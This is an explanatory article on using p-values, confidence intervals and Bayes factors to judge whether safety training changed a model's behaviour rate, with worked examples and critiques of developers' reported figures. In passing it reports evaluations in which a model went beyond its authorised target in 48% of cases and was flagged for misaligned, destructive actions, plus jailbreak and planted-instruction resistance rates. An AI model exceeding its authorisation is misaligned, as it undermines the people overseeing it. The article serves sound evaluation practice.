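# Bayes factors and p-values for judging whether a safety intervention changed a model's behaviour

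## The claim that a safety measure changed a model's behaviour, and two ways to test it

Developers use safety interventions, such as further training, input or output filters, and added instructions, to change how often an AI model does something. Whether an intervention worked is partly a statistical question, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time and nobody can test it on every prompt it will receive. Evaluators therefore count how often a behaviour occurs in a sample of responses from before the intervention and in another sample from after it. They then have to judge how strongly any difference between the two counts suggests that the intervention changed the model's behaviour.

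The usual tool for that judgement is the p-value, which measures how surprising the counts would be if nothing had changed. The main Bayesian alternative is the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses ("nothing changed" and "something changed") predicted the counts. To compute a Bayes factor, an analyst must also state, before looking at the data, how large the change might be. Statisticians disagree about whether this requirement is the method's main strength or its main weakness, and the answer affects how far a reader should trust a developer's claim that a model has become safer.

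### From prompts to two counts

The evaluator runs the old and new versions of the model on the same set of prompts. A judge then labels each response as showing the behaviour or not. The judge may be a person or, given the number of responses, another model. Each version's behaviour rate is the share of its responses labelled as showing the behaviour.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated judge scored the updated version as 91% compliant with the desired behaviour, against 77% for the earlier one. Clinicians also compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, and found 52% fewer undesired answers on the same subject in a sample of 630. If the 1,000 conversations can be treated as independent, the 14-point gap in the automated scores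 is more than eight standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical error in an estimate due to random sampling). The choice between a Bayes factor and a p-value doesn't matter for a gap that large, but it starts to matter when the gap is modest or the behaviour is rare.

Both the prompts and the judge can distort the counts before any statistical analysis. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its new tests around cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Choosing prompts this way is sensible for finding failures, but it can bias a before-and-after comparison. Suppose an evaluator collects prompts on which the old model failed once and uses those failures as the "before" count. Some of those failures happened by chance, so the rate would fall on a second run even if the training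 had done nothing. Drawing fresh responses from the old model for the "before" count removes this problem.

Judges make mistakes too. The clinicians whom OpenAI consulted agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. When a behaviour is rare, false alarms cause most of the error in the count. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses adds about ten false alarms for every 500 responses, so observed counts of 32 and 17 might reflect true counts closer to 22 and 7. The behaviour would then have fallen by about two thirds, rather than the half that the raw counts suggest. This error would affect both a p-value and a Bayes factor computed from the raw counts.

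### "Rarer" and "unchanged"

After an intervention, developers usually want to claim both that a bad behaviour became rarer and that the rest of the model's behaviour stayed the same. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes both claims. In long test conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the company added its new safety notes to everyday chats, it found responses "broadly comparable", with no meaningful user preference either way. Anthropic made the second kind of claim in the 2026 system card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. It said the models performed similarly to earlier ones on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, though with some regressions in discussions of suicide and self-harm.

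Counts that would be surprising if nothing had changed support the claim that a behaviour became rarer. But unsurprising counts do not by themselves support the claim that nothing changed, because a small enough test will produce them whatever the intervention did.

The wording of reports often leaves the statistical claim unclear. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as "significantly less likely" than its predecessor to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. "Significantly" could mean "by a large amount", or that a p-value fell below 0.05, which can happen in a large test even when the difference is small.

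### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model to stop some unwanted behaviour. An evaluator draws 500 prompts at random for the old version and a fresh 500 for the new one, samples one response to each prompt, and has a judge label all the responses.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Behaviour rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 32 | 468 | 6.4% |
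| After training | 17 | 483 | 3.4% |

The design makes the responses independent, meaning that once the behaviour rate is known, the label on one response gives no information about the label on another. With 50 prompts and ten responses to each, the 500 responses would hold less information than 500 independent ones, because responses to the same prompt tend to get the same label. Running both versions on the same 500 prompts would also be a good design, but it would need a method that uses the pairing.

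The rate fell by three percentage points. For the tests, statisticians often work with odds instead of rates. The odds of the behaviour were 32 to 468 before training, or 0.068, and 17 to 483 after it, or 0.035. The second divided by the first is an odds ratio of 0.51, so training roughly halved the odds. The natural logarithm of this ratio, called the log odds ratio, is −0.66. A log odds ratio of zero means no change, and halving and doubling the odds move it equally far from zero in opposite directions. The estimate follows a normal distribution fairly closely unless the counts are very small.

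Its standard error is approximately the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four counts:

√(1/32 + 1/468 + 1/17 + 1/483) = 0.31

Almost all of that comes from the 32 and the 17. The rule also implies that a study with variance V (the standard error squared) must have at least 16/V observations. *Overstating the evidence*, an article on errors in meta-analysis, describes using this minimum to catch studies that report impossible precision. For the variance here, the minimum is about 170. Because the behaviour is rare, the evaluator's 1,000 labelled responses give only the precision that about 170 would give in the ideal case, where half the responses in each group show the behaviour.

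A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −1.27 to −0.06 in log odds, or 0.28 to 0.94 as odds ratios. The data are reasonably compatible with a 72% fall in the odds and also with a 6% fall, which a developer might not think worth the cost of the training.

### What the p-value measures

The null hypothesis is that the intervention left the behaviour rate exactly as it was, so the true log odds ratio is zero. The observed value is 2.16 standard errors below zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.03. By the usual convention, a result is "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05, so the evaluator can report a significant reduction.

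Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value more strictly, as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the one observed if every assumption of the model is correct. The null hypothesis is only one of those assumptions. A small p-value suggests that at least one of them is wrong, but doesn't show which. The training may have changed the model's behaviour, the judge may have changed between the two runs, or the evaluator may have tested twelve behaviours and reported only the one with the smallest p-value.

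The same authors list 25 common misreadings of p-values, intervals and power. Several of them matter for a p-value of 0.03 in a safety report:

- There is not a 3% probability that the training did nothing, nor a 97% probability that it worked.
- There is not a 3% probability that chance alone produced the difference. The calculation assumes that chance alone was at work, so its result cannot be the probability of that assumption.
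- The effect need not be large, or large enough to matter. With enough responses, a trivial change produces a tiny p-value.
- Had p come out at 0.30, that would not have shown that the rate stayed the same.

The first misreading does the most harm. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 filters, of which 10 work and 90 do nothing, and its test detects a working filter 60% of the time. At the 0.05 threshold, it can expect 6 true successes and 4.5 false ones (5% of 90). About 43% of the filters with significant results would then be useless, even though each passed a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. That share depends on how many of the candidate filters work, which a p-value does not measure.

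People who work with statistics often make this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In a much-copied survey from 1986, 70 academic psychologists judged six false statements about a result with p = 0.01, and three of the statements were each endorsed by 60% to 86% of them. In a later study, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both of two questions on whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. People also misread confidence intervals. When 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval, about 2% rejected them all. The 95% in a 95% interval is how often the procedure captures the true value across repeated studies, not the probability that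 a particular interval contains it. The reviewers did not pool the figures because the questions and populations varied so much, and they found some questionnaires ambiguous or wrong, but the errors appeared in every group surveyed.

### The Bayes factor, and why it needs a prior over effect sizes

Many of those respondents evidently took the p-value for a probability that the hypothesis is true. No calculation from the data alone can supply that, but the Bayes factor supplies the part that the data contribute. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of a decade of statistical reform, explain it as how much better one hypothesis predicted the observed data than another did. In symbols,

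BF10 = p(data | alternative) / p(data | null)

A BF10 of 5 means the data were five times as probable under the alternative hypothesis as under the null. Its inverse, BF01, is the probability of the data under the null divided by their probability under the alternative.

The denominator is easy to calculate. Under the null hypothesis the true log odds ratio is zero, so the normal curve centred on zero gives the probability density for an estimate of −0.66. The numerator is harder because the hypothesis that the rate changed doesn't give a density for that estimate until someone specifies how much the rate changed.

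Suppose, to keep things simple, that the training could have had only two effects if it had any: it halved the odds of the behaviour, or it cut them tenfold. A halving predicts a log odds ratio of −0.69, very close to the −0.66 observed, and makes the data about 10 times as probable as the null does. A tenfold cut predicts −2.30, more than five standard errors away. Under the normal approximation, the null predicted the data about 150,000 times better than that. (The approximation is crude so far from the estimate, and working from the raw binomial counts brings the factor down to some thousands, but the tenfold cut is a hopeless prediction on either calculation.)

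The Bayes factor against the null is 10.3 for one version of "the rate changed" and nearly zero for the other. Reporting only the higher figure would be misleading, because some non-zero effect always fits the data at least as well as zero, so a comparison that chooses the effect size afterwards can never favour the null. Choosing one size beforehand is legitimate, but the result then depends on a single guess. The other option is to average over the possible effects. With equal weight on the two, the Bayes factor is half of 10.3 plus half of nearly zero, or about 5.2. An evaluator who had expected a dramatic effect, and had put nine tenths of the weight on the tenfold cut, would get 1.0 from the same 49 cases of the behaviour, which is no evidence either way.

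Those weights form a prior over effect sizes, a probability distribution describing, before the data, how large the change is likely to be if there is one. The averaged probability of the data is the marginal likelihood, and the Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. In practice the effect could take any value, so the sum becomes an integral:

p(data | alternative) = ∫ p(data | θ) π(θ) dθ

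Here θ is the log odds ratio and π(θ) is the prior. The null hypothesis puts all its weight on θ = 0, so it needs no averaging over effect sizes. Averaging penalises a vague alternative, because prior weight on effects that the data rule out lowers the alternative's average likelihood.

*Informed Bayesian Inference for the A/B Test* (Gronau, Raj K. N. and Wagenmakers, 2019) presents software for comparisons like this one. Its invented example also has 500 cases in each group, though the cases are employees who do or do not quit. The example gives θ a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. This standard deviation is called the prior scale and written τ. Setting τ to 1 places 95% of the prior's weight on odds ratios between about 0.14 and 7.1, a range that Gronau and colleagues consider wide enough to cover reasonable effects but not so wide that it unduly favours the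 null. A developer who knows that such training usually has small effects can set τ lower, and this choice can change the Bayes factor greatly, even moving it from one side of 1 to the other. The overall level of the behaviour, before and after taken together, is also unknown and needs a prior, but Gronau and colleagues report that this prior makes relatively little difference.

The Bayes factor also depends on which directions of effect the alternative allows. The two-point alternative above allowed only falls, whereas the p-value of 0.03 counted extreme results in both directions. *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis* (van Doorn, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from an experiment on how quickly 78 people saw a figure hidden in a stereogram. The Bayes factor is 4.6 when the alternative allows an effect only in the predicted direction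 and 2.3 when it allows both. Both figures are valid, because the two alternatives make different predictions.

A Bayes factor also only compares one hypothesis with another. As van Doorn and colleagues point out, the favoured hypothesis can still describe the data very badly. If the 500 responses were really ten answers to each of 50 prompts, both hypotheses would wrongly assume that the responses were independent, and the Bayes factor would not reveal the error.

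### Two priors with different jobs

The Bayes factor is not the probability that the training worked, any more than the p-value is. Getting from one to the other takes Bayes' rule, which has a convenient form in odds:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of the alternative against the null before seeing the data, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. In the equal-weight example, the Bayes factor was 5.2. Someone who thought the training was as likely as not to have an effect should now put the probability of an effect at about 84%. A sceptic who has seen nine out of ten such interventions do nothing starts from odds of 1 to 9 and arrives at a probability of about 36%. Both multiply their prior odds by 5.2, so an evaluator can report the Bayes factor and let readers supply their own prior odds.

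That division of labour works only if the two readers accept the same prior over effect sizes, because that prior is already part of the Bayes factor. People often confuse it with the prior probability of a hypothesis, since both are called "priors". The prior probability is how likely it is, before seeing the data, that the training did anything. The prior over effect sizes describes how large the effect would be if there was one. A reader can be very doubtful that the training did anything and still expect a large effect if it did, as one might with a drastic but untried method. The software of Gronau and colleagues has separate settings for the two. By default, it gives the null hypothesis a probability of one half and an increase and a decrease one quarter each, and it puts a normal prior on the log odds ratio. Changing the three probabilities doesn't affect the Bayes factor for any one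 of these hypotheses against another, but changing the normal prior does.

### Words for the numbers

Evaluators often describe Bayes factors in words. Following Harold Jeffreys, van Doorn and colleagues call a value between 1 and 3 weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part II* splits the top category into "strong" (10 to 30), "very strong" (30 to 100) and "extreme" (above 100).

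The cut-offs are conventions, and a Bayes factor of 2.9 supports nearly the same conclusion as one of 3.1. *Bayesian alternatives for common null-hypothesis significance tests in psychiatry* avoids the labels in its worked examples because no rigid scheme suits every context and implausible claims should need more evidence than usual. Context matters for safety claims because wrongly believing that a dangerous behaviour has become rarer may be far worse than having to run another thousand prompts.

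Patra and Jha's running example is a trial of a reading app with 100 pupils in each group. The p-value is 0.034, about the same as in the training example. With a normal prior over effect sizes, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is about 2.2. The result is statistically significant by the convention for p-values, but weak evidence by the convention for Bayes factors.

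## The case for p-values and confidence intervals

The main attraction of p-values for anyone judging a developer's claims is that an evaluator can compute one without saying how large an effect the training was likely to have. In the worked example, evaluators who put different prior weights on a halving and a tenfold cut got Bayes factors of 5.2 and 1.0 from the same counts. Evaluators who agree on the test get the same p-value from those counts, whoever employs them, and nobody can improve it by choosing a different prior.

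The method also limits false alarms. Suppose an evaluator fixes the number of responses and the test in advance, and reports a change only when p is below 0.05. If the intervention does nothing, the evaluator will wrongly report a change at most about 5% of the time, regardless of the behaviour rate or anyone's prior beliefs. The share of passing interventions that are useless can be much higher (43% in the example of the 100 filters), but the limit still helps a regulator. Of every 1,000 useless filters that developers submit, about 50 will pass, and a second independent test will cut that to two or three.

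In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) published six principles on what p-values can and cannot show. It had never before taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar report in *The ASA Statement on p-Values* that the experts who worked on it found both points of agreement and points of intense disagreement fairly easily. Under one principle, a p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model. The other five principles set limits. A p-value does not give the probability of a hypothesis or the size of an effect, and by itself it is not a good measure of evidence. Nobody should base a policy decision only on whether p crossed a threshold, and researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed.

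Defenders of p-values can accept all of this. The statement lists confidence intervals, Bayes factors and other methods as possible supplements or replacements, but adds that all of them "rely on further assumptions". Yoav Benjamini titled his published comment on the statement "It's not the p-values' fault", and Deborah Mayo titled hers "Don't throw out the error control baby with the bad statistics bathwater". Error control means limiting false alarms, and it depends on using a test that fits the design.

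### Which test fits which design

When each version of the model answers its own sample of prompts, as in the worked example, the usual choice is a two-proportion test. It pools the samples to estimate a common behaviour rate of 4.9%, the best estimate if the training did nothing. At that rate, the difference between two samples of 500 has a standard error of 1.37 percentage points. The observed fall of 3 points is 2.20 standard errors from zero, so p is 0.028. (The log odds ratio gave 0.031 because it uses a slightly different approximation.)

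Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It treats the total of 49 responses that show the behaviour as fixed. If the training did nothing, those 49 should be divided between the two sets of 500 as if all 1,000 responses had been shuffled and split in half. A split at least as uneven as 32 to 17 occurs in 3.9% of shuffles, so p is 0.039. The test's false-alarm rate stays at or below the stated level even when the counts are tiny, but the test is conservative, so it misses some real changes.

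A developer could report the most favourable of the three p-values (0.028, 0.031 and 0.039), but the gain would be small compared with how much the choice of prior can change a Bayes factor.

When both versions answer the same prompts, neither of these tests is right, because some prompts are more likely than others to bring out the behaviour in either version. McNemar's test uses the pairing. Suppose the same totals of 32 and 17 came from a single set of 500 prompts, and that 10 prompts produced the behaviour in both versions:

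| | Behaviour after training | No behaviour after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour before training | 10 | 22 |
| No behaviour before training | 7 | 461 |

The test excludes the 471 prompts on which both versions gave the same result. On the other 29, the behaviour disappeared 22 times and appeared 7 times. If the training did nothing, each change was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 7 is 0.008. This is much stronger evidence against the null hypothesis than separate samples gave with the same behaviour rates. If the two versions had never failed on the same prompt, there would be 49 changes, split 32 to 17, and p would be about 0.04. A reader who sees only "6.4% before, 3.4% after" can't tell these cases apart, so an evaluator who reuses prompts should publish the four counts.

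### Forty tests at once

Developers usually test more than one behaviour. Suppose a training run changes nothing, and an evaluator runs independent tests of 40 behaviours at the 0.05 threshold. The expected number of false alarms is 40 × 0.05 = 2. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, so a developer who reports only significant results will usually have a false alarm to report. If the behaviours are related, the expected number is still two, but the false alarms tend to occur together.

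The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.00125 to count as significant, and the probability of any false alarm is then at most 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and detects slightly more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results instead of the chance of having any.

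The fall from 32 to 17 isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00125. The second count would have to be 11 or lower for the two-proportion test to find a significant fall. The correction also makes real changes much harder to detect. If the true rates were 6.4% and 3.4%, an evaluation with 500 responses per version would detect the fall about 60% of the time at the 0.05 threshold, but only about 15% of the time at 0.00125.

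A stricter threshold misses more real effects, which is acceptable for claimed improvements but harder to accept when the question is whether something got worse. A threshold that keeps a developer from announcing a lucky success can also let the developer dismiss a real regression. An evaluator might reasonably correct for multiple comparisons when testing claimed improvements, and use fresh prompts to retest any behaviour that appears to have worsened.

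### Advice for model evaluators

In 2024, evaluators commonly printed the highest score in bold without further statistical analysis. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, applied standard methods from other sciences to evaluations. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger unseen set, so that a score has a standard error. The article recommends reporting that standard error and the number of questions beside each score, adjusting the standard error when questions come in related groups, and comparing two models through their differences on each question. If two models' scores on individual questions have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference without requiring more questions.

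Miller also gives a formula for how many questions an evaluation needs. For separate samples it comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of the two variances) / (difference)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a fall from 6.4% to 3.4%, the variances are 0.064 × 0.936 and 0.034 × 0.966, and n is about 810 responses per version. The worked example has 500, so it was always somewhat likely to miss an effect of the size it found. Miller's own example, a paired comparison meant to detect a three-point difference, arrives at 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. An arithmetic slip inflates the 969: the example has pairing cut the variance by a third instead of a half, and the correct figure is about 730.

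Many evaluations are far smaller than that, particularly when experts have to write or grade the questions. Miller's standard errors rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that an average over many independent observations is roughly normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this approximation on small samples. They drew true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the CLT contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

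The standard formula is least accurate near 0% and 100%, where rates in safety evaluations often fall. With one bad response in 50, it gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%. With none in 50, it gives 0% to 0%, which would mean the behaviour never occurs. Wilson's interval, an alternative from 1927, gives 0.4% to 10.5% for one in 50, and it stayed close to its stated coverage in the simulations.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for a single model, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior for comparing two models on small samples, so they don't really favour p-values. They also cite a 1969 result that Fisher's exact test matches a Bayesian analysis whose priors assume that one model always succeeds and the other always fails. An evaluator who runs Fisher's test doesn't have to believe this, and the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on it. But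 the test's caution has the same effect as a rather odd prior, which complicates the claim that p-values do without priors.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) gives the most detailed advice for small evaluations. It presents evalstats, a software package that chooses a statistical method based on data type and sample size. Arawjo based these choices on simulations with yes-or-no results, continuous scores and five-point ratings. Some simulations used synthetic data, with success rates from 2% to 98%. The rest used small random subsets of large benchmark results, with the full set supplying the true answer. The recommendations mostly concern samples of 15 to 100. The package reports no statistics below 15, a cutoff that Arawjo describes as only loosely informed by the simulations.

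The package puts confidence intervals ahead of p-values, and an interval on the paired difference ahead of separate intervals for each model. For yes-or-no results it uses the Bonett–Price interval, which makes a small adjustment to the counts before applying the normal formula. In the synthetic tests this interval contained the true difference 97.9% of the time on average, and at least 91.7% of the time in every scenario. Intervals from the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data and which many researchers use by default, contained it 78% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired data did nearly as well as Bonett–Price on average and slightly worse in its worst scenario, so small samples alone don't require Bayesian methods. For the 500 paired prompts above, the Bonett–Price interval for the fall runs from 0.8 to 5.1 percentage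 points. Treating the samples as separate would give roughly 0.3 to 5.7.

For the accompanying p-value, Arawjo chose the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. This lowers the p-value in the paired example from 0.008 to 0.005. In synthetic trials where the null hypothesis was true, the ordinary McNemar test gave false alarms about 1% of the time and the mid-p version about 2%, both well under the nominal 5%. The mid-p version also detected more of the real differences (33% against 28%). But its false-alarm rate reached 7.7% in the worst scenario, so unlike the ordinary test, it doesn't guarantee a rate of at most 5%.

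Arawjo's findings about automated judges are more damaging to the case for p-values. A p-value limits false alarms about the labels. If the labels come from a model that favours one version's style, there can be a real difference in labels without any difference in behaviour. In one simulation with strong judge bias, a judge whose yes-or-no labels agreed closely with human ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) still produced false alarms about 37% of the time. Arawjo also had six language models grade 860 student essays on four topics. Testing for a difference between topics gave a p-value of 0.0002 with the models' averaged scores and 0.47 with scores from trained human raters.

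The remedy is to have people label a random subset of the responses, at least 15 and preferably 30 per condition. A method called prediction-powered inference then uses the subset to estimate the judge's errors, correct the comparison and account for the uncertainty in that correction. In the essay example, the corrected p-value was 0.31. More responses without human labels would not have helped, because they would only have made the test more sensitive to the judge's bias.

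### What developers print beside their rates

Most evaluations don't follow this advice. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models was an early exception among developers and gave simple confidence intervals for a number of its scores. Miller judged some of these intervals too narrow because Meta's calculation did not account for groups of questions that shared a passage.

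OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports statistical uncertainty inconsistently. One table gives 95% confidence intervals for refusal rates on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful help out of a model). For requests that combine text and images, OpenAI writes that the new model generally improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". That sentence doesn't give a p-value, the number of prompts or the test used. OpenAI also reports that resistance to malicious instructions planted in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, with no interval or sample size beside the figures.

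The sentence about hate shows why the missing numbers matter. Suppose each model had answered 500 prompts and unsafe answers had risen from 25 to 40. A two-proportion test gives p = 0.054, so a developer could truthfully call a 60% increase in failures "not statistically significant". With 50,000 prompts per model, a non-significant result would rule out all but a very small regression. A confidence interval for the difference would show readers which of these cases applied. To claim that there was no meaningful regression, the developer would need an equivalence test, which checks whether the change lies within a margin set in advance.

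A large sample size can also give a false impression of precision. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. As in the worked example, the precision of this comparison depends mostly on the number of flags. Even with 54,000 tasks per model, a fall from 32 flags to 17 would give a p-value of about 0.03, while a fall from 3,200 to 1,700 would give one very close to zero.

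Sometimes a missing sample size hardly affects the test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in a new evaluation and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. With only 25 independent trials of each model, Fisher's test would still give a p-value below 0.0001. But without the number of trials, the reader can't work out how close to zero the new model's true rate is.

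Confidence intervals also don't remove the bias from choosing prompts on which the older model fails. OpenAI designed the jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so a comparison with GPT-6 Astra could produce a tiny p-value partly for that reason. An attacker that OpenAI had not used in training generated half the prompts. This helps show whether the new model learned to resist only familiar attacks, but it doesn't make the comparison fair.

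### How much evidence is p = 0.03?

The main objection to p-values, which appears in the ASA statement, is that a p-value near 0.05, taken alone, "offers only weak evidence against the null hypothesis". That wording was debated at some length during drafting, but simple arithmetic supports it. If an intervention does nothing, p falls between 0.04 and 0.05 about 1% of the time. If the intervention works and the test has an 80% chance of detecting it, p falls in that range about 2.7% of the time. Such a result is therefore less than three times as likely when the intervention works as when it doesn't, far below the 20 to 1 that many readers would infer from "significant at the 5% level". At p = 0.03 the ratio is about 4.

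One reply is that nobody should read the p-value alone. In the worked example, the confidence interval runs from a 72% fall in the odds to a 6% fall, and a reader who sees that one end is close to no change is unlikely to think the matter settled. This is good advice, but while the interval adds information about the size of the effect, it doesn't add evidence that there is one. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, a 95% interval built from the same approximation as the p-value excludes zero exactly when p is below 0.05.

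The other reply is to demand a smaller p-value. Patra and Jha recount a 2018 proposal to lower the default threshold to 0.005, and a counter-proposal that researchers should justify a threshold for each case. An ASA task force concluded in 2021 that p-values and significance tests remain valid tools when people apply and interpret them properly. If the laboratory with 100 filters used the 0.005 threshold, and ran larger tests so that it still detected 60% of the working filters, it could expect 6 true successes and 0.45 false ones. About 7% of its significant results would then be useless filters, instead of 43%.

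Larger tests cost more money, but usually less in this field than in medicine. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6.4% to 3.4% at the 0.005 threshold, an evaluator would need about 1,370 responses per version instead of 810. The extra cost is modest if a model can generate the responses and a checked judge can label them, but much higher if experts must grade each response or if the behaviour takes hours of agent work to elicit. The training in the worked example has not yet passed at this stricter threshold. The evaluator should plan a larger test on fresh prompts rather than add responses until p drops below 0.005, because stopping that way would invalidate the guaranteed limit on false alarms.

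## The case for Bayes factors

For a result of p = 0.03, a rough Bayes factor is how many times more often that value turns up when an intervention works than when it does nothing. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, worked out the full method in the 1930s because he thought a result counts against "no change" only if some stated alternative predicted it better.

Suppose a developer expects training to have a large effect, with an estimate four standard errors below zero, but the estimate is only two below. The p-value is just under 0.05, so the result is significant. But the estimate is halfway between what the developer predicted and what "no change" predicts, so it favours neither hypothesis. Had the developer expected an effect of five standard errors, the same result would favour "no change" by about 12 to 1. A smaller effect would fit the result better, but that is a different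 hypothesis, and someone has to state it.

Jeffreys also objected that a p-value counts results more extreme than the one observed. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, quote his complaint that such a test rejects a hypothesis because "it has not predicted something that has not happened". They illustrate the problem with a scale that sometimes sticks at 100 and flashes a light, which means the true weight is above 100. If heavy weights count against a hypothesis, a stuck scale is stronger evidence against it than a genuine reading of 100. Calculating a p-value amounts to treating every genuine reading as a stuck one, because it replaces "the estimate was 2.16 standard errors from zero" with "the estimate was at least that far from zero".

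In the example of the 100 filters, 10 of which work, about 43% of the filters with p below 0.05 are useless. Among those with p between 0.04 and 0.05, the share is about 71%, because the working filters produce most of the very small p-values. *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) makes the same point with simulated drug trials in which half the drugs do nothing. Of the drugs with p close to 0.05, at least 23% are useless however large the real effects are, and the share is typically close to 50%. For p close to 0.01, the minimum is 7% and the typical share is 15%.

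### How high the Bayes factor can go

An evaluator who doesn't want to commit to a prior over effect sizes can still ask how large the Bayes factor could be under the most favourable one. Berger and Sellke did this for four classes of prior, each narrower than the last. Their formulas give these ceilings for the fall from 32 to 17:

| Priors allowed under the alternative | Highest possible BF10 |
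| --- | --- |
| Any prior at all | 10.4 |
| Symmetric about zero | 5.2 |
| Symmetric, with a single peak at zero | 3.5 |
| Normal, centred on zero | 2.9 |

The first ceiling is exp(z²/2), where z = 2.16 is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. An analyst could reach it only by putting all the prior weight on a log odds ratio of exactly −0.66, which would require knowing the estimate in advance.

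A symmetric prior puts as much weight on a rise as on a fall, so half its weight goes to effects that the data nearly rule out, and the ceiling halves. A prior with a single peak at zero can't give more weight to −0.66 than to smaller effects such as −0.1, so some of its weight goes to changes that predict the data hardly better than the null does. A normal prior also puts some weight on very large effects, most of which predict the data poorly. Its ceiling is exp((z² − 1)/2)/z, which it reaches only if its scale is about 0.59.

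Berger and Sellke regard symmetry as part of any "objective" analysis, since a lopsided prior favours particular effects. Symmetry is a reasonable default for a scientist with no stake in the direction, but it is less obviously right for training designed to make a behaviour rarer. An alternative hypothesis that allows only decreases would roughly double the last two ceilings. But even 10.4 is well short of the 20 to 1, or better, that many readers would infer from p = 0.03.

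A p-value of 0.05 matches the probability of the null only if the analyst's assumptions are strongly biased against the null. Berger and Sellke calculated that, for the null to end up with a probability of 5%, the analyst would have to give it a probability of only 15% at the start and then choose the symmetric prior that made the data count most against it.

### A ceiling from the p-value alone

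Sellke and colleagues found a ceiling that needs only the p-value. When the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 throughout. When the intervention works, small p-values are more common and the density slopes downwards. A simple family of such slopes is

f(p) = ξ p^(ξ−1), with ξ between 0 and 1

Setting ξ to 1 gives the flat density of the null, and smaller values pile up more of the probability near zero. Because the null density is 1, the Bayes factor for any given ξ is just the height of this curve at the observed p. The height is greatest when ξ = −1/ln p, which is below 1 only if p is below 1/e, or about 0.37. Substituting that value gives

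BF10 ≤ 1/(−e p ln p)

An analyst who is unsure of ξ can average over it with any prior, but the average can't exceed the highest value. Sellke and colleagues also proved the bound for a much wider class of alternatives. They required only that p-values concentrate near zero in the sense that the smaller the cut-off, the more likely a p-value below it is to be below half of it.

| p-value | Highest BF10 | Lowest probability of the null, from even prior odds |
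| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 0.03 | 3.5 | 22% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.005 | 13.9 | 7% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 2% |

The ceilings agree closely with those for symmetric priors that have a single peak at zero. They don't cover every possible alternative, as the 10.4 above shows. *From p-Values to Posterior Probabilities of Hypothesis* (Vélez, Pérez and Pericchi, 2022) credits Vovk with proposing the same formula in 1993. *Testing Precise Hypotheses* (Berger and Delampady, 1987) had already found the gap between p-values and such bounds with binomial counts as well as with normal data.

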